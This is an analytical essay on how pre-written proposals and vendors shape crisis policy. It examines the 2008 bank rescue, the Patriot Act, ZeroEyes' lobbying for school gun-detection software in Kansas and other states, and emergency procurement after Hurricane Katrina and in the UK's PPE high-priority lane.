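gabsherm claims in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on preparing for an AI crisis, that the content of crisis laws is determined "almost entirely by proposals that were already written". The post gives three American examples: the 2008 bank rescue, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the cyber incident reporting law of 2022. In each, the draft came from inside government. The statutes and the earlier documents support part of the claim.

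In April 2008, two Treasury officials wrote a bank rescue plan nicknamed "Break the Glass". It proposed that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, and listed alternatives, including insuring the assets or buying shares in the banks. On September 20, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy such assets. gabsherm dates the three-page bill to months before the crisis, confusing it with the April plan.

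The House of Representatives rejected a much-expanded version on September 29, and Congress passed another four days later. The Treasury's bill would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions. The final Act allowed review, released the money in stages, and set up a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. It also restricted executive pay at participating firms and temporarily raised the limit on insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000.

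Officials had presented the bill mainly as a way to buy mortgage assets. In October, however, the Treasury committed $250 billion to buying shares in banks, which the Act's broad definition of a "troubled asset" permitted, and in November it abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets. The April plan had also included the option of buying bank shares, so the advance work mattered partly because it covered alternatives. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues in a 2026 report that the response to the financial crisis also depended on central banks, finance ministries and legal powers that already existed.

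The president signed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long and complicated law, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Birkland cites it as a change made without real analysis. Congress could move so fast because much of the text was familiar. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for broader wiretap powers, which Congress left out of its 1996 terrorism law. A House committee had also approved an early version of some of the money-laundering provisions in 2000. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft little more than a week after the attacks.

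Lawmakers substantially changed the Justice Department's proposal. They set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. They also required the government to charge a detained foreign terrorism suspect or begin deportation within seven days, a limit the department's proposal did not include.

Old proposals can still fit a new event. Parts of the Patriot Act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission identified poor sharing as one of the failures before the attacks. But Congress could not have been very confident of this when it passed the Act in October 2001, and nobody had time to separate those parts from others that had much less to do with the attacks.

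Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy for cyber security. In March 2020, the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Nine months later, news broke that hackers had used SolarWinds software to enter federal agencies and many companies. Congress passed a reporting law that drew on the commission's recommendation in March 2022, fifteen months after the news broke.

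By then criminals had also attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major fuel line in May 2021 and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The Act requires operators to report serious incidents to the federal cyber security agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The ransom deadline addresses a concern that grew sharply after the commission reported. Congress left the agency to decide, through later rules, which firms the law covers and which incidents count, so much of its content was still undecided when the president signed it.

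The commission's largest success came through the annual defence act, a predictable opportunity to legislate, rather than through a crisis. Both houses had passed that year's act, which contained some two dozen of the commission's recommendations, just before the SolarWinds breach became public in December 2020.

In these cases the main idea came from earlier drafts, and the bargaining after the crisis mostly added limits, oversight and deadlines, so "almost entirely" is too strong. A writer looking for examples of preparation chose the cases, so we cannot tell from them how many crisis laws had no earlier draft. Officials had prepared legal powers, which nobody was selling. The three laws show that governments use existing proposals when they are in a hurry, but not that vendors write those proposals.

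### Do the streams run separately?

Kingdon's critics doubt that the streams are independent. The same people often work in more than one, especially in small places. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of Texas schools by Robinson and Eller, who found it hard to separate the people who raised problems from those who proposed solutions. *Problems, Politics, and Policy Streams in Policy Implementation* tests this with ten years of data on toxic releases and on how American states carried out three environmental laws. The effects of problems, policies and politics depended on one another. But that study covers what happens after a law passes, while Kingdon wrote about how issues reach the agenda.

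Defenders reply that the separation is a tool of analysis. Tracking the three streams separately lets a researcher notice when a solution came first, which a model that starts from the problem would hide. Béland and Howlett make the separation easier to check by giving each stream a typical group: scientists and other experts who define problems, networks devoted to a particular policy tool, and political coalitions that fight for adoption. If the groups have the same members, the streams are not separate in that case.

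The risk of capture probably rises when the three streams are not independent. A company that publishes research on a threat, sells protection against it and lobbies the committee responsible is active in all three, so it does not need to wait for somebody else to describe the problem. When the streams are independent, officials get at least one account of the event from people with nothing to sell.

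### Explaining and predicting

The other main complaint is that the framework works best in hindsight. Paul Sabatier, a leading policy theorist, objected that windows seem to appear in these accounts like a *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage to settle the plot of an ancient play. Researchers can conclude that a window was open if a law passed and closed if none did. The cyber reporting law is open to this objection, because a writer who knows that it passed could choose SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline or Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as the event that opened the window.

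Researchers' loose use of the theory adds to the problem. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory's main texts, but only 334 whose abstracts showed that they applied it. An earlier review found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on their definitions.

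Cairney and Zahariadis respond with five hypotheses that evidence could contradict. One is that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if skilled entrepreneurs can show policymakers, while a window is open, that an available solution already has support among specialists. To test this, researchers must define an open window without looking at the outcome and include windows in which nothing changed. Chatham House also offers conditions for success, including a clear cause, harm shared by all the major powers and institutions ready to act. It derived them from three past crises whose outcomes it knew, so they also need to be tested on new crises.

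The framework may never let researchers predict when the next window will open, because that depends on when a dam fails or an attacker succeeds. It does suggest what they could list beforehand, namely the drafts officials have on file, the recommendations of old commissions and the products vendors already sell. They could later check how much of the response came from that list.

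## How sellers prepare for that period and get their product into law

A proposal is ready for a policy window only if somebody has maintained it through years when few people were asking for it. That may be a loose network of specialists or a single firm. A network is usually content if government adopts its type of tool, whoever supplies it. A firm also needs government to choose its own version, so it takes a close interest in the specification.

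### Who keeps a solution ready

In *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, Voß and Simons (2014) called such a network an instrument constituency. An instrument is a policy tool, such as a tax, a permit or an insurance scheme. The members may be academics, consultants, officials, businesspeople or campaigners, and they don't have to agree about politics or even about what the tool is for. Some design it, others write guidance on it or evaluate it, and this shared work ties them together.

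In *Instrument constituencies*, Voß and Simons studied emissions trading, in which a government limits total pollution, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms buy and sell them. Voß (2007), in *Innovation processes in governance*, had already traced the idea from US air pollution policy to EU climate policy and found that it developed partly independently of the problems governments used it for. Voß and Simons found that two types of promise sustained it. Functional promises are of public benefits, such as cheaper cuts in pollution. Structural promises are of new posts, research money or consulting work for the people involved if governments adopt the tool. They write that experts come to devote themselves to the instrument and also to earn a living from it.

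Béland and Howlett found a similar network around social insurance, in which payroll contributions entitle workers to benefits. Germany introduced social insurance under Bismarck in the late nineteenth century, and scholars and officials elsewhere soon took it up. The American Association for Labor Legislation promoted it as an answer to both illness and unemployment. The International Labour Organization later promoted it around the world, and clashed with the World Bank when the Bank endorsed private pension accounts. Governments then had at least some choice, because two constituencies were offering rival answers.

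Policy scholars call the experts who define problems an epistemic community, and the political allies who fight for adoption an advocacy coalition. Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee (2017), in *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making*, concede that the same people can belong to more than one group. The groups are easier to tell apart when public concern moves to another problem. An epistemic community of marine biologists, for example, will probably go on studying the oceans and may accept a new remedy, while an instrument constituency will keep its remedy and look for another problem.

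*Instrument constituencies in the policy process* (Piross, 2024) reviewed 17 case studies and rated the habit of offering the same policy tool for new problems among the most distinctive signs of an instrument constituency, a group that promotes a particular tool. In Mexico, a scheme that paid people to protect ecosystems began as environmental policy and later became a remedy for poverty. In Germany, "cluster" policies, which support groups of related firms and research institutes, were first justified as regional development and later as a way to make research internationally competitive.

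Scholars worry that such networks oversupply their tool. As experts concentrate on one tool, they spend less time on the alternatives, and officials hear less about those alternatives. Piross cites a finding that the Mexican scheme probably crowded out more effective conservation programmes. Another of the studies looked at fuel taxes that pay for roads. In the United States, a constituency that included road engineers and car makers kept the tax in place while it became steadily less effective. The Australian constituency was weaker and failed to keep its tax in place.

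These scholars admit that the evidence is thin. When Béland and Howlett wrote, researchers had tested the concept only on emissions trading and conservation credit trading. Piross found that later case studies varied in how well they ruled out other explanations. The 17 cases also cannot show how common these networks are. Piross left out a study of Italian administrative reform because it gave too little detail on the theory's claims. That study had considered an instrument constituency as an explanation and found no support for it. Oversupply is even harder to prove, because a researcher would have to know how much of the tool a country needed.

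### When the promoter is a firm

A vendor can belong to an instrument constituency, but its income depends on the tool more directly than a professor's does. Other members can change their minds about the tool, as the World Bank did with private pension accounts. It grew more critical of them from the late 1990s, after less sympathetic experts joined its leadership, and the campaign for them lost some of its support. A firm with a single product would be unlikely to survive if it turned against that product.

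Competing firms all gain when a legislature decides to fund the type of software they sell, but each gains far more if the law describes only its own product. Much of their competition is therefore over which features the law requires, and this can distract lawmakers from deciding whether to buy the software at all.

A firm is less worrying than a network in one respect. Officials know that a sales representative is selling and can allow for it, but they may trust a report by an apparently neutral expert. Svallfors and colleagues, whom Piross cites, warned that in Swedish health care, once a single network writes most of the expert reports, special interests can join it and divert the tool from its original purpose.

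### How ZeroEyes reached the Kansas budget

In the American market for school gun detection, one company built a product, obtained an official designation, hired lobbyists, demonstrated the product to a committee, and promoted the criteria that lawmakers then wrote into statute. It also came close to securing a grant that only its customers could use.

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. *Kansas and Missouri Lawmakers Tried Funding AI Weapon Detection Technology* (Dunn, 2024) reports that some months later Mike Lahiff, a former Navy SEAL, picked up his daughter from school and found her distraught after an active-shooter drill. He asked how the school used its security cameras and learned that staff mostly checked the footage after an incident. He and other veterans founded ZeroEyes, whose software searches live video from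 existing cameras for guns. When the software flags a possible gun, an employee in an operations centre checks the image and alerts the school and the police if the gun looks real. The company aims to do all this within ten seconds.

ZeroEyes developed its software in response to a problem, but the software was a ready-made product by the time of later shootings, such as the one at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022.

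The company then obtained a federal designation. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because firms feared that lawsuits after a terrorist attack could ruin them if their security products failed. A firm can ask the Department of Homeland Security to designate its product a "qualified anti-terrorism technology". The department reviews evidence that the product is effective, among other things. Designation caps what the seller may have to pay in lawsuits arising from an act of terrorism. A firm can sell to schools without it. In a press release, ZeroEyes (2024) described its product as the only AI system for detecting guns on video that had the designation. When state legislatures required the designation, they made the seller's protection from lawsuits a condition for receiving public money.

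Tim Carpenter (2024), in *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts*, reported that ZeroEyes had lobbied successfully in Utah, Texas, Florida and Michigan. In 2024 it hired four lobbyists in Kansas and others in more than a dozen other states. The Kansas lobbyists targeted the annual schools budget, a predictable policy window, so the company did not have to wait for a shooting in the state.

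In February, Kristey Williams, the Republican who chaired the Kansas House committee on the schools budget, invited Kieran Carroll, the company's chief strategy officer, to give a presentation and urged that it include a live demonstration. The hearing was "informational," so rival vendors had no chance to speak. Carroll quoted $8.5 million a year to monitor 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings, or about $260 per camera. The total was more than the $5 million the state gave out each year for all school safety projects.

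Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* that Representative Adam Thomas, a Republican, initially proposed naming ZeroEyes in the legislation. The final version dropped the name but kept a list of requirements that only ZeroEyes met. Tim Carpenter found the same features in Carroll's presentation or on the company's website. The table shows what a school could learn from the main requirements.

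| Requirement in the Kansas bill | What a school could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A patent on the technology | The invention was new, which does not show that it works well |
| Federal anti-terrorism designation | The department reviewed the product at the seller's request |
| Use in at least 30 states | Many buyers have chosen it |
| Detection of three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations | How finely the software sorts guns, but not how many it misses |
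| Software developed in the United States without third-party or open-source data | Where the software and its data came from |
| An operations centre with highly trained analysts | People check the alerts |
| No collection of biometric or personally identifiable data | Students have some protection of their privacy |

Some of these requirements are sensible, but none of the ones that Lieb and Hanna or Tim Carpenter listed set a minimum share of guns the software had to detect or a maximum number of false alarms. A functional specification would have set both and let any firm try to meet them. When The Beacon (2025) asked, it found that ZeroEyes does not publish its rate of false alerts.

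The Kansas budget bill offered to match districts' spending dollar for dollar. The conference report (Kansas Legislature, 2024) also set aside the state's competitive bidding law and required the education department to publish a list of qualifying firms, which at the time would have contained one name. A district could hire another firm but would get no state money for it. Williams argued that student safety left no time for ordinary bidding and that no other product was suitable. A year later, lawmakers doubled the money and provided for bidding.

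The House passed the budget by 115 votes to 2 and the Senate by 35 to 2. The bill also paid for the state's public schools, so the votes are weak evidence of how many legislators wanted the software.

### Objections, vetoes and a second attempt

ZeroEyes' rival Omnilert was a Virginia firm that had moved from emergency alerts into gun detection. It had customers in hundreds of schools and monitored 7,500 cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, but it operated in fewer than 30 states and had applied for but not received a patent and the federal designation. Its marketing vice president, Mark Franken, asked the governor's office to remove the criteria and told Tim Carpenter that the firm "would love to bid". Omnilert had its own interest in the outcome and had hired lobbyists in a couple of other states. It objected to how lawmakers were choosing a seller, not to the spending on gun detection.

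Jason Stoddard, who directs school safety for a Maryland county and chairs the National Council of School Safety Directors, called the technology "absolutely wonderful" but thought it was probably not what 95% of American schools needed most. Money for one product leaves less for door locks, shatter-resistant windows, communication systems and security staff. The council formed partly to resist vendors who pitch particular products to lawmakers.

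Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company paid legislators to write it into their bills. If legislators did write it in, Alaimo said, they were doing their homework and making sure they got a vetted technology. Alaimo later told Dunn that the standards were necessary because some companies could detect guns on a large scale and others could not. The argument has some merit, because a small school district cannot test AI software itself, and a federal review or a long list of customers is a reasonable substitute. But Iowa's lawmakers kept the federal review without limiting the market to one company, by giving sellers until July 2025 to obtain the designation.

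In May 2024 Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, vetoed the Kansas wording. Insurance Journal reported that she said it would have turned the programme "into a no-bid contract" and that schools should be free to spend the money on other safety measures. Legislators had already adjourned, so they could not override the veto. Missouri's governor also vetoed that state's funding. Reports by Lieb and Hanna, Insurance Journal and Dunn show that the company's record in the states was mixed by mid-2024.

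| State | What lawmakers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Passed a 2023 law that required the federal designation | State grants paid for the software in some schools |
| Utah | Passed a 2023 law with the same requirement | The state school board approved a contract with ZeroEyes and a partner |
| Florida | Passed a 2024 bill for ZeroEyes technology in two counties | A cost of about $929,000 |
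| Iowa | Passed a 2024 bill that required schools to install gun-detection software | Rivals had until July 2025 to obtain the designation |
| Missouri | Approved $2.5 million in matching grants, with the designation required | The governor vetoed the funding |
| Kansas | Approved $5 million in grants with the full list of criteria | The governor struck out the criteria and kept the money |
| Colorado and Wisconsin | Proposed bills that required the designation | Lawmakers removed the requirement by amendment |

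Utah passed its law before it awarded the contract. According to the company's account in Campus Security Today's *Utah State Legislature Funds Gun Detection Technology and Incident Management System* (2024), the 2023 law set requirements for gun-detection software and authorised the state board to select a vendor. The contract covered every public school in the state. The board formally made the choice, but Lieb and Hanna reported that ZeroEyes appeared to be the only firm that qualified.

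Supporters in Kansas tried again in 2025. FastDemocracy's *HB 2381* (2025) shows that a separate bill for a gun-detection programme did not get past committee. Lawmakers instead put $10 million for the programme in the budget. Kelly let it stand because it included competitive bidding, although The Beacon reported that some lawmakers doubted the competition would be real. KSAL's *School Gun Detection Program Launches* reports that the state's attorney general, Kris Kobach, launched the programme in January 2026 and that it pays for ZeroEyes software on schools' existing cameras. According to the Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*, the money is awarded first come, first served, up to $500,000 per district. At the price Carroll quoted in 2024, $10 million would cover the basic service in every school building for about fourteen months.

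### Fitting the problem to the product

Lawmakers wanted to prevent school shootings, and Thomas hoped the software would prevent gun violence in schools. ZeroEyes sold a narrower product. The company explained in a handout for Iowa lawmakers that it sent alerts only for brandished guns, not holstered ones. To get from the lawmakers' aim to this product, one has to restate the problem several times, from preventing shootings to reaching a gunman sooner, then to seeing the gun sooner, and finally to seeing a gun that somebody is holding in front of a camera.

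Each restatement is reasonable but leaves something out. Once the aim is to reach the gunman sooner, nobody needs to discuss how a teenager got a gun or who missed the warning signs. Narrowing the aim to seeing a gun in somebody's hand also leaves out hidden guns. The company's head of sales told The Beacon that the software would have helped at Parkland, where the gunman took out the weapon in a stairwell with a camera. But the man who killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017 had carried his guns into a hotel hidden in suitcases.

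The narrow version also made the product easier to support. Carroll described ZeroEyes as nonpartisan and said it was keeping out of debates about gun rights, civil rights and mental health. Piross reports that Simons and Voß expect instrument constituencies to do this, because describing a tool in technical terms keeps it out of party conflict. Jo Ella Hoye, a Democratic representative in Kansas, did not oppose the technology but was frustrated that lawmakers kept looking for new ideas instead of passing stricter gun laws. Alaimo agreed that people should argue about gun laws and mental health, but said the company wanted to do something immediately.

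This is a fair answer to Hoye, since a legislature that will not change its gun laws can still take other steps. It is a weaker answer to Stoddard, because door locks are no more partisan than cameras and were relevant without a lobbyist restating the problem.

Other products depend on different descriptions of what went wrong. In September 2024 a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia. A student later told legislators that the attacker had walked through the front doors with a concealed weapon. That account supports the case for scanners at the entrance, but not for software that looks for visible guns. Blad (2026) reported in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that by March 2026 the Georgia House had passed a bill to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Its sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that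 includes Apalachee. The bill would also accept ordinary metal detectors and wands, so it would not limit schools to one firm's product, although lawmakers mostly discussed AI systems.

Legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island proposed similar requirements. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, urged a "tactical pause", warning that states may pay for the equipment at first but districts then have to find money for software contracts, upkeep and staff. Pluribus News reported Alaimo's defence that districts did not have to buy gun-detection technology. A mandate would remove that choice, though Georgia's schools could still pick the type of detector.

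At Uvalde, police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom where the gunman was. The delay, which could be described as a failure of police training and command, inspired Justin Marston, the founder of Mithril Defense, to develop drones that remote pilots fly at a gunman inside a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The drones make a piercing noise, fire pepper balls and can ram an attacker. They have worked in simulations but have never been used in a real shooting.

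Blad (2026) reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test the drones with state grants. News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026) put Florida's spending at more than $1.1 million over two years. A Georgia legislator who supported the project told the Inquirer that hundreds of colleagues had agreed to it by voting for the budget that paid for it. As in Kansas, a vote for a budget is poor evidence of support for one item in it.

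In October 2026 an attacker shot through the locked doors of an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, and killed three children and a teacher, Education Week reported. A firm that makes stronger doors could describe that failure accurately, so a seller can restate a problem to suit its product without saying anything false. Officials need someone with no product to sell to tell them which weaknesses matter most across all their schools.

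In 2024 Alaimo stressed that ZeroEyes did one thing. By July 2026 the company was describing its product as a platform for weapons detection and threat intelligence (ZeroEyes 2026). The new description is only a slogan in a press release, but a broader product can fit more problems.

### Kansas with and without the product

The Kansas veto gives an unusually good indication of what the state would have done in 2024 if nobody had sold gun-detection software, because it removed the law's preference for that software. According to the Kansas State Department of Education, the $5 million remained, and the governor asked the department to run the grants as it had the year before, with defibrillators added to the list of things schools could buy. In that earlier round, 188 districts had asked for a total of $14 million for safety and security projects. Without the software, the state would probably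 have divided the same money among projects the districts had chosen. The comparison is imperfect because the software was still on sale after the veto.

So the product changed the policy. Would officials also have chosen it after comparing it with the alternatives, without the seller's influence on how they saw the problem? In 2024 the House committee heard one firm at a hearing closed to its rivals, and the bill's criteria matched that firm's own sales material. The result can fairly be called capture of the response, although the governor stopped the bill before it took effect. This did not require dishonesty, and Williams and Thomas appear to have believed in the product.

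The 2025 programme is harder to judge. The law called for competitive bidding and ZeroEyes became the supplier, which is some evidence for its claim to be the best firm of its type, though its lobbying and head start may also have helped. But bidding of this sort compares sellers of gun detection only with each other, not with locks or security staff. Williams pointed out that no school had to take the money, but schools that preferred locks could not spend it on them.

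Evidence of what schools choose when they have to pay is limited. Dunn sent public records requests to 31 schools in the Kansas City area in 2024 and found that none had yet bought ZeroEyes. The president of a security firm that had partnered with ZeroEyes told Dunn that many schools would install it at once if they had the funding. An administrator in Olivet, Michigan, where a state grant covered the software for two years, called the grant "a selling point". These accounts suggest that schools welcome the software when somebody else pays but otherwise buy other things first. If so, the legislature's decision to reserve money for gun detection did more to put the software into Kansas schools than the choice of supplier did.

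## Buying under emergency rules

When Kansas lawmakers set aside the state's bidding law in 2024, they argued that student safety could not wait for bids. Procurement law in Britain and the United States already lets officials choose a firm without competition when delay would put lives at risk. This saves weeks, but it also changes which firms are likely to get the contract.

### What the exemption removes

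Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Ordinarily, the buyer publishes what it needs, invites bids, compares them against criteria it has announced, and awards the contract. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK COVID-19 inquiry's volume on procurement, gives minimum periods of 40 to 65 days for this process. Under an emergency exemption, the buyer can instead make a direct award by negotiating with a firm it has picked. The table compares the two procedures under the rules that applied in England in 2020.

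| Step | Ordinary purchase | Emergency direct award |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the need | The buyer advertises the contract and describes what it wants | The buyer need not advertise |
| Invite bids | Firms have a fixed period in which to bid | The buyer may approach one firm, with no minimum period |
| Compare | The buyer scores rival bids against announced criteria | The buyer checks an offer against its own standards and recent prices |
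| Award | The buyer publishes the result | The buyer must still publish a notice within 30 days |

*Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, lists four conditions for using the exemption. The urgency must be genuine, the events behind it must have been unforeseeable, the usual timetable must be impossible to meet, and the buyer must not have caused the urgency. The last condition is awkward for the British government, because Hallett blames much of the scramble of 2020 on the government's failure to plan.

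In a case about contracts for masks and gowns, High Court judge O'Farrell (2022) held that officials making direct awards must still treat comparable suppliers equally, although they need not publish their selection criteria.

The House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff's *Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in Hurricane Katrina Contracts* (2006) describes two exceptions to the competition rules in American law. An agency may limit competition in an emergency, and it may award a sole-source contract when only one firm can supply what it needs. Officials must justify either in writing and get a senior colleague's approval for larger sums. The second exception doesn't depend on urgency, so a specification that only one product can meet, like the one in the Kansas bill, may be enough to avoid a competition.

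Sellers probably gain the most influence over a policy when officials skip the first step, advertising the need. An official who has to advertise a need must write it down before any firm makes an offer. Otherwise, the official may first describe the need while talking to a seller.

### Who gains from speed

The market for personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns and gloves, shows why firms with goods ready to sell do well in a crisis. NHS England's chief commercial officer told the High Court that in 2020 deals often failed within minutes of being confirmed because other buyers had outbid the NHS. Sellers wanted large deposits immediately and offered the same goods to several governments at once. British officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible once it was two weeks old, so firms with a full warehouse or a claim on a factory's output could win sales over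 firms whose better masks would take a month to produce.

Firms that already have a government contract also have an advantage. In March 2020 the body that buys for the NHS in England had framework agreements with ventilator suppliers, which set the terms for later purchases. It sent requests to those suppliers on 4 March and placed its first contracts on 9 March. By 12 March it had largely exhausted this route, and the government turned to overseas sellers and to British manufacturers who had never made ventilators.

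By the end of July 2020 the British government had awarded new pandemic contracts worth £17.3 billion. Of this, £10.5 billion went to suppliers without any competition and £6.7 billion went directly to firms on framework agreements. Officials opened less than £0.2 billion, about 1%, to competing bids. The framework firms had usually won an earlier competition, so their advantage is easier to defend, though they had competed to supply ordinary quantities under normal conditions.

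A firm may also have a contact in government who can get its offer read. This was valuable when more than 15,000 suppliers sent the British government offers of PPE, far more than officials could read promptly.

### Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, federal agencies awarded private contractors more than $10.6 billion for recovery work by the end of June 2006. Democratic staff on a House committee counted 1,237 contracts of $500,000 or more, worth a total of $10.1 billion. Agencies awarded 30% of these contracts after full and open competition and 47% as sole-source contracts.

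The staff accepted that urgency justified no-bid contracts in the first weeks, but the practice continued. FEMA placed 51% of its contract dollars without full competition in September 2005, 93% in October and 57% in December, according to News On 6's *70 percent of Katrina contracts awarded without full bidding*. One very large contract can greatly change a monthly figure, so the October peak may mean less than it seems. Still, if urgency had been the only reason, the share should have fallen quickly. That October, FEMA's acting director promised to reopen four large contracts for managing temporary housing, which the agency had awarded in haste. In May 2006 a senior official conceded that this would not happen.

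The staff worked for politicians who were about to fight an election, but they relied on more than 550 reports by government auditors and investigators. A Republican-led House select committee similarly found that agencies had awarded most contracts with limited or no competition, according to *Report Highlights Problematic Katrina Contracting Practices* (2006), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The $8.75 billion that the staff attached to 19 troubled contracts is the value of those contracts, not the amount wasted.

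After Hurricane Katrina, contractors hired to cover damaged roofs with blue tarpaulins passed the work to subcontractors, who passed it on again, and each firm took a fee. According to one press account, the government paid an average of $2,480 per roof for work that should have cost less than $300. Either competition or more supervision might have lowered that price. FEMA had 36 procurement officials when the storm hit, and experts had recommended at least 172.

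The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that FEMA had spent $3 million on 4,000 camp beds that nobody used and $10 million renovating a military barracks that housed six people. GAO blamed FEMA's failure to define what it needed. Competitive bidding would not have helped, because several firms could have bid to supply the same unnecessary beds. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that a seller talked FEMA into either purchase.

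GAO also found that neither FEMA nor the Army Corps of Engineers, which handled much of the recovery, had adequate contracts in place before the storm. The select committee recommended signing contracts ahead of each hurricane season. In August 2006 FEMA awarded new temporary housing contracts for future disasters to Shaw, Bechtel, CH2M Hill and Fluor, all of which had held no-bid Katrina contracts, according to The New York Sun's *Millions Wasted on No-Bid Katrina Contracts*. They may have been the best candidates because of their experience, some of which came from those no-bid contracts.

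### The high-priority lane in Britain

In 2019 the NHS's main buyer in England spent an average of £5 million a month on 208 million items of PPE. In March 2020 it spent £50 million on 417 million. The average cost per item rose about fivefold, from 2.4p to 12p, although the mix of items probably changed too. Governments around the world were bidding for the same goods, so an open competition in Britain could not have prevented most of this rise.

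That month the Department of Health and Social Care set up a new unit to buy PPE alongside the existing system. It awarded all of its roughly 400 PPE contracts directly. Most firms made their offers through an online form, but some businesspeople wrote to ministers and MPs, who passed the offers on and then asked officials for updates. To limit these interruptions, officials created a separate mailbox and team for offers that came through ministers, MPs, peers and senior officials. This became the high-priority lane, or VIP lane, which ran until May 2020.

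The lane helped suppliers mainly by saving them time. Its staff tried to contact each supplier within 24 hours and gave each one a caseworker, while offers on the ordinary form waited in a backlog. Under a rule from April 2020, an offer was high priority if it was labelled "VIP", or if it came from a large company and met a volume threshold, which was a million items for most masks. After that, every offer faced the same technical and financial checks. But officials dealt with recent offers first and discarded old ones, much as the office in Glynn and colleagues' model drops problems once its queue is full. An offer that reached the checks early was therefore more likely to succeed.

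Hallett's figures compare the results.

| Measure | High-priority lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that won a contract | 54 of 430 (13%) | 160 of 15,194 (1%) |
| Contracts and their value | 117, worth £4.2 billion | 257, worth about £4.4 billion |
| Contracts placed directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a quality problem once checks were complete | 21 | 19 |

An earlier count by the National Audit Office put the success rates at about 10% for the priority route and under 1% for the ordinary one. Officials argued that this comparison was misleading because the ordinary route attracted fraudsters, people offering small batches of handmade PPE, and firms that did not sell PPE. O'Farrell agreed that the audit figures could not settle the matter, since nobody had compared the merits of the offers.

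Hallett's later data show that, among winning offers, those from the lane did worse. The lane's contracts more often went to intermediaries than to manufacturers, had higher average unit prices for each type of PPE, and more often had performance problems. The data on manufacturers have gaps, and the price comparison doesn't account for contract dates or product specifications. The lane's offers were probably accepted earlier, when prices were high, which may explain part of the price difference. Both sides can be partly right, since a typical offer in the lane may have been better than a typical offer on the form, even though the lane's successful offers were worse than the successful ones outside it.

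Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a link to the governing Conservatives and none had a known link to another party. Hallett notes that most referrals came from ministers' offices, which would produce this pattern even if nobody planned it. Meller Designs, a fashion company, won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Its owner was a friend of the minister Michael Gove and had donated to his leadership campaign. When the owner emailed Gove's private office to offer PPE, Gove asked his staff to make sure officials followed up. Officials' documents mentioned the connection to Gove. Gove told the inquiry that he had no influence over the awards.

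O'Farrell ruled in January 2022 that the lane was unlawful. She held that a large volume of urgently needed goods justified early attention, but a referral from a senior person did not. PestFix, which had six contracts worth about £340 million, and Ayanda Capital, which had one worth £252.5 million, had both come through the lane. The third supplier in the case, Clandeboye, won two contracts together worth more than £100 million without a referral. The judge thought it highly likely that PestFix and Ayanda would have won their contracts anyway, because they offered large quantities of goods that hospitals needed, so she refused to make a formal declaration against the government.

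Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions, but concluded that the lane was biased towards people with connections to government. The published findings are incomplete because a restriction order is keeping back the chapter on PPE Medpro, a company that won contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral to the lane, while a criminal investigation continues, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*.

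Fraud also accounts for little of the money lost. The UK government and the devolved administrations spent about £14.9 billion on PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The government estimates PPE fraud at £256 million, less than 3% of the waste (McKeon, 2026, *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*).

### Corruption, connections and discretion

Leeson and Sobel (2008), in *Weathering Corruption*, compared federal disaster relief with convictions for public corruption in American states from 1990 to 1999. They estimated that an extra $100 of FEMA relief per resident raised corruption in the average state by nearly 102%. They argued that sudden money gives officials more opportunities to steal or trade favours. *Blame the Weather*, their summary of the work, describes a $1.2 million contract to replace bus shelters after a 1997 typhoon in Guam, which the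 governor's chief of staff illegally awarded to a business rival in return for support in the next election.

Cordis and Milyo (2015), in *Don't Blame the Weather*, reproduced the result with the original conviction figures, which come from a Justice Department survey of prosecutors. But when they ran the same regressions on individual court records, the link disappeared and many of the estimates turned negative. The survey appears to include many postal workers convicted of stealing or destroying mail, which has no obvious connection to disaster relief.

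Cordis and Milyo also extended the period to 1986–2008 and counted only convictions of state, local and FEMA officials, the people most likely to handle relief money. They again found no significant effect. Convictions also didn't jump after Katrina in the five states that received the most aid per resident. They published the replication in a journal in 2021.

The evidence that disaster money causes corruption is weak, but conviction data cover only crimes that prosecutors discover and prove. A study of convictions would have missed the favourable treatment that the high-priority lane produced, because it led to no finding of corruption.

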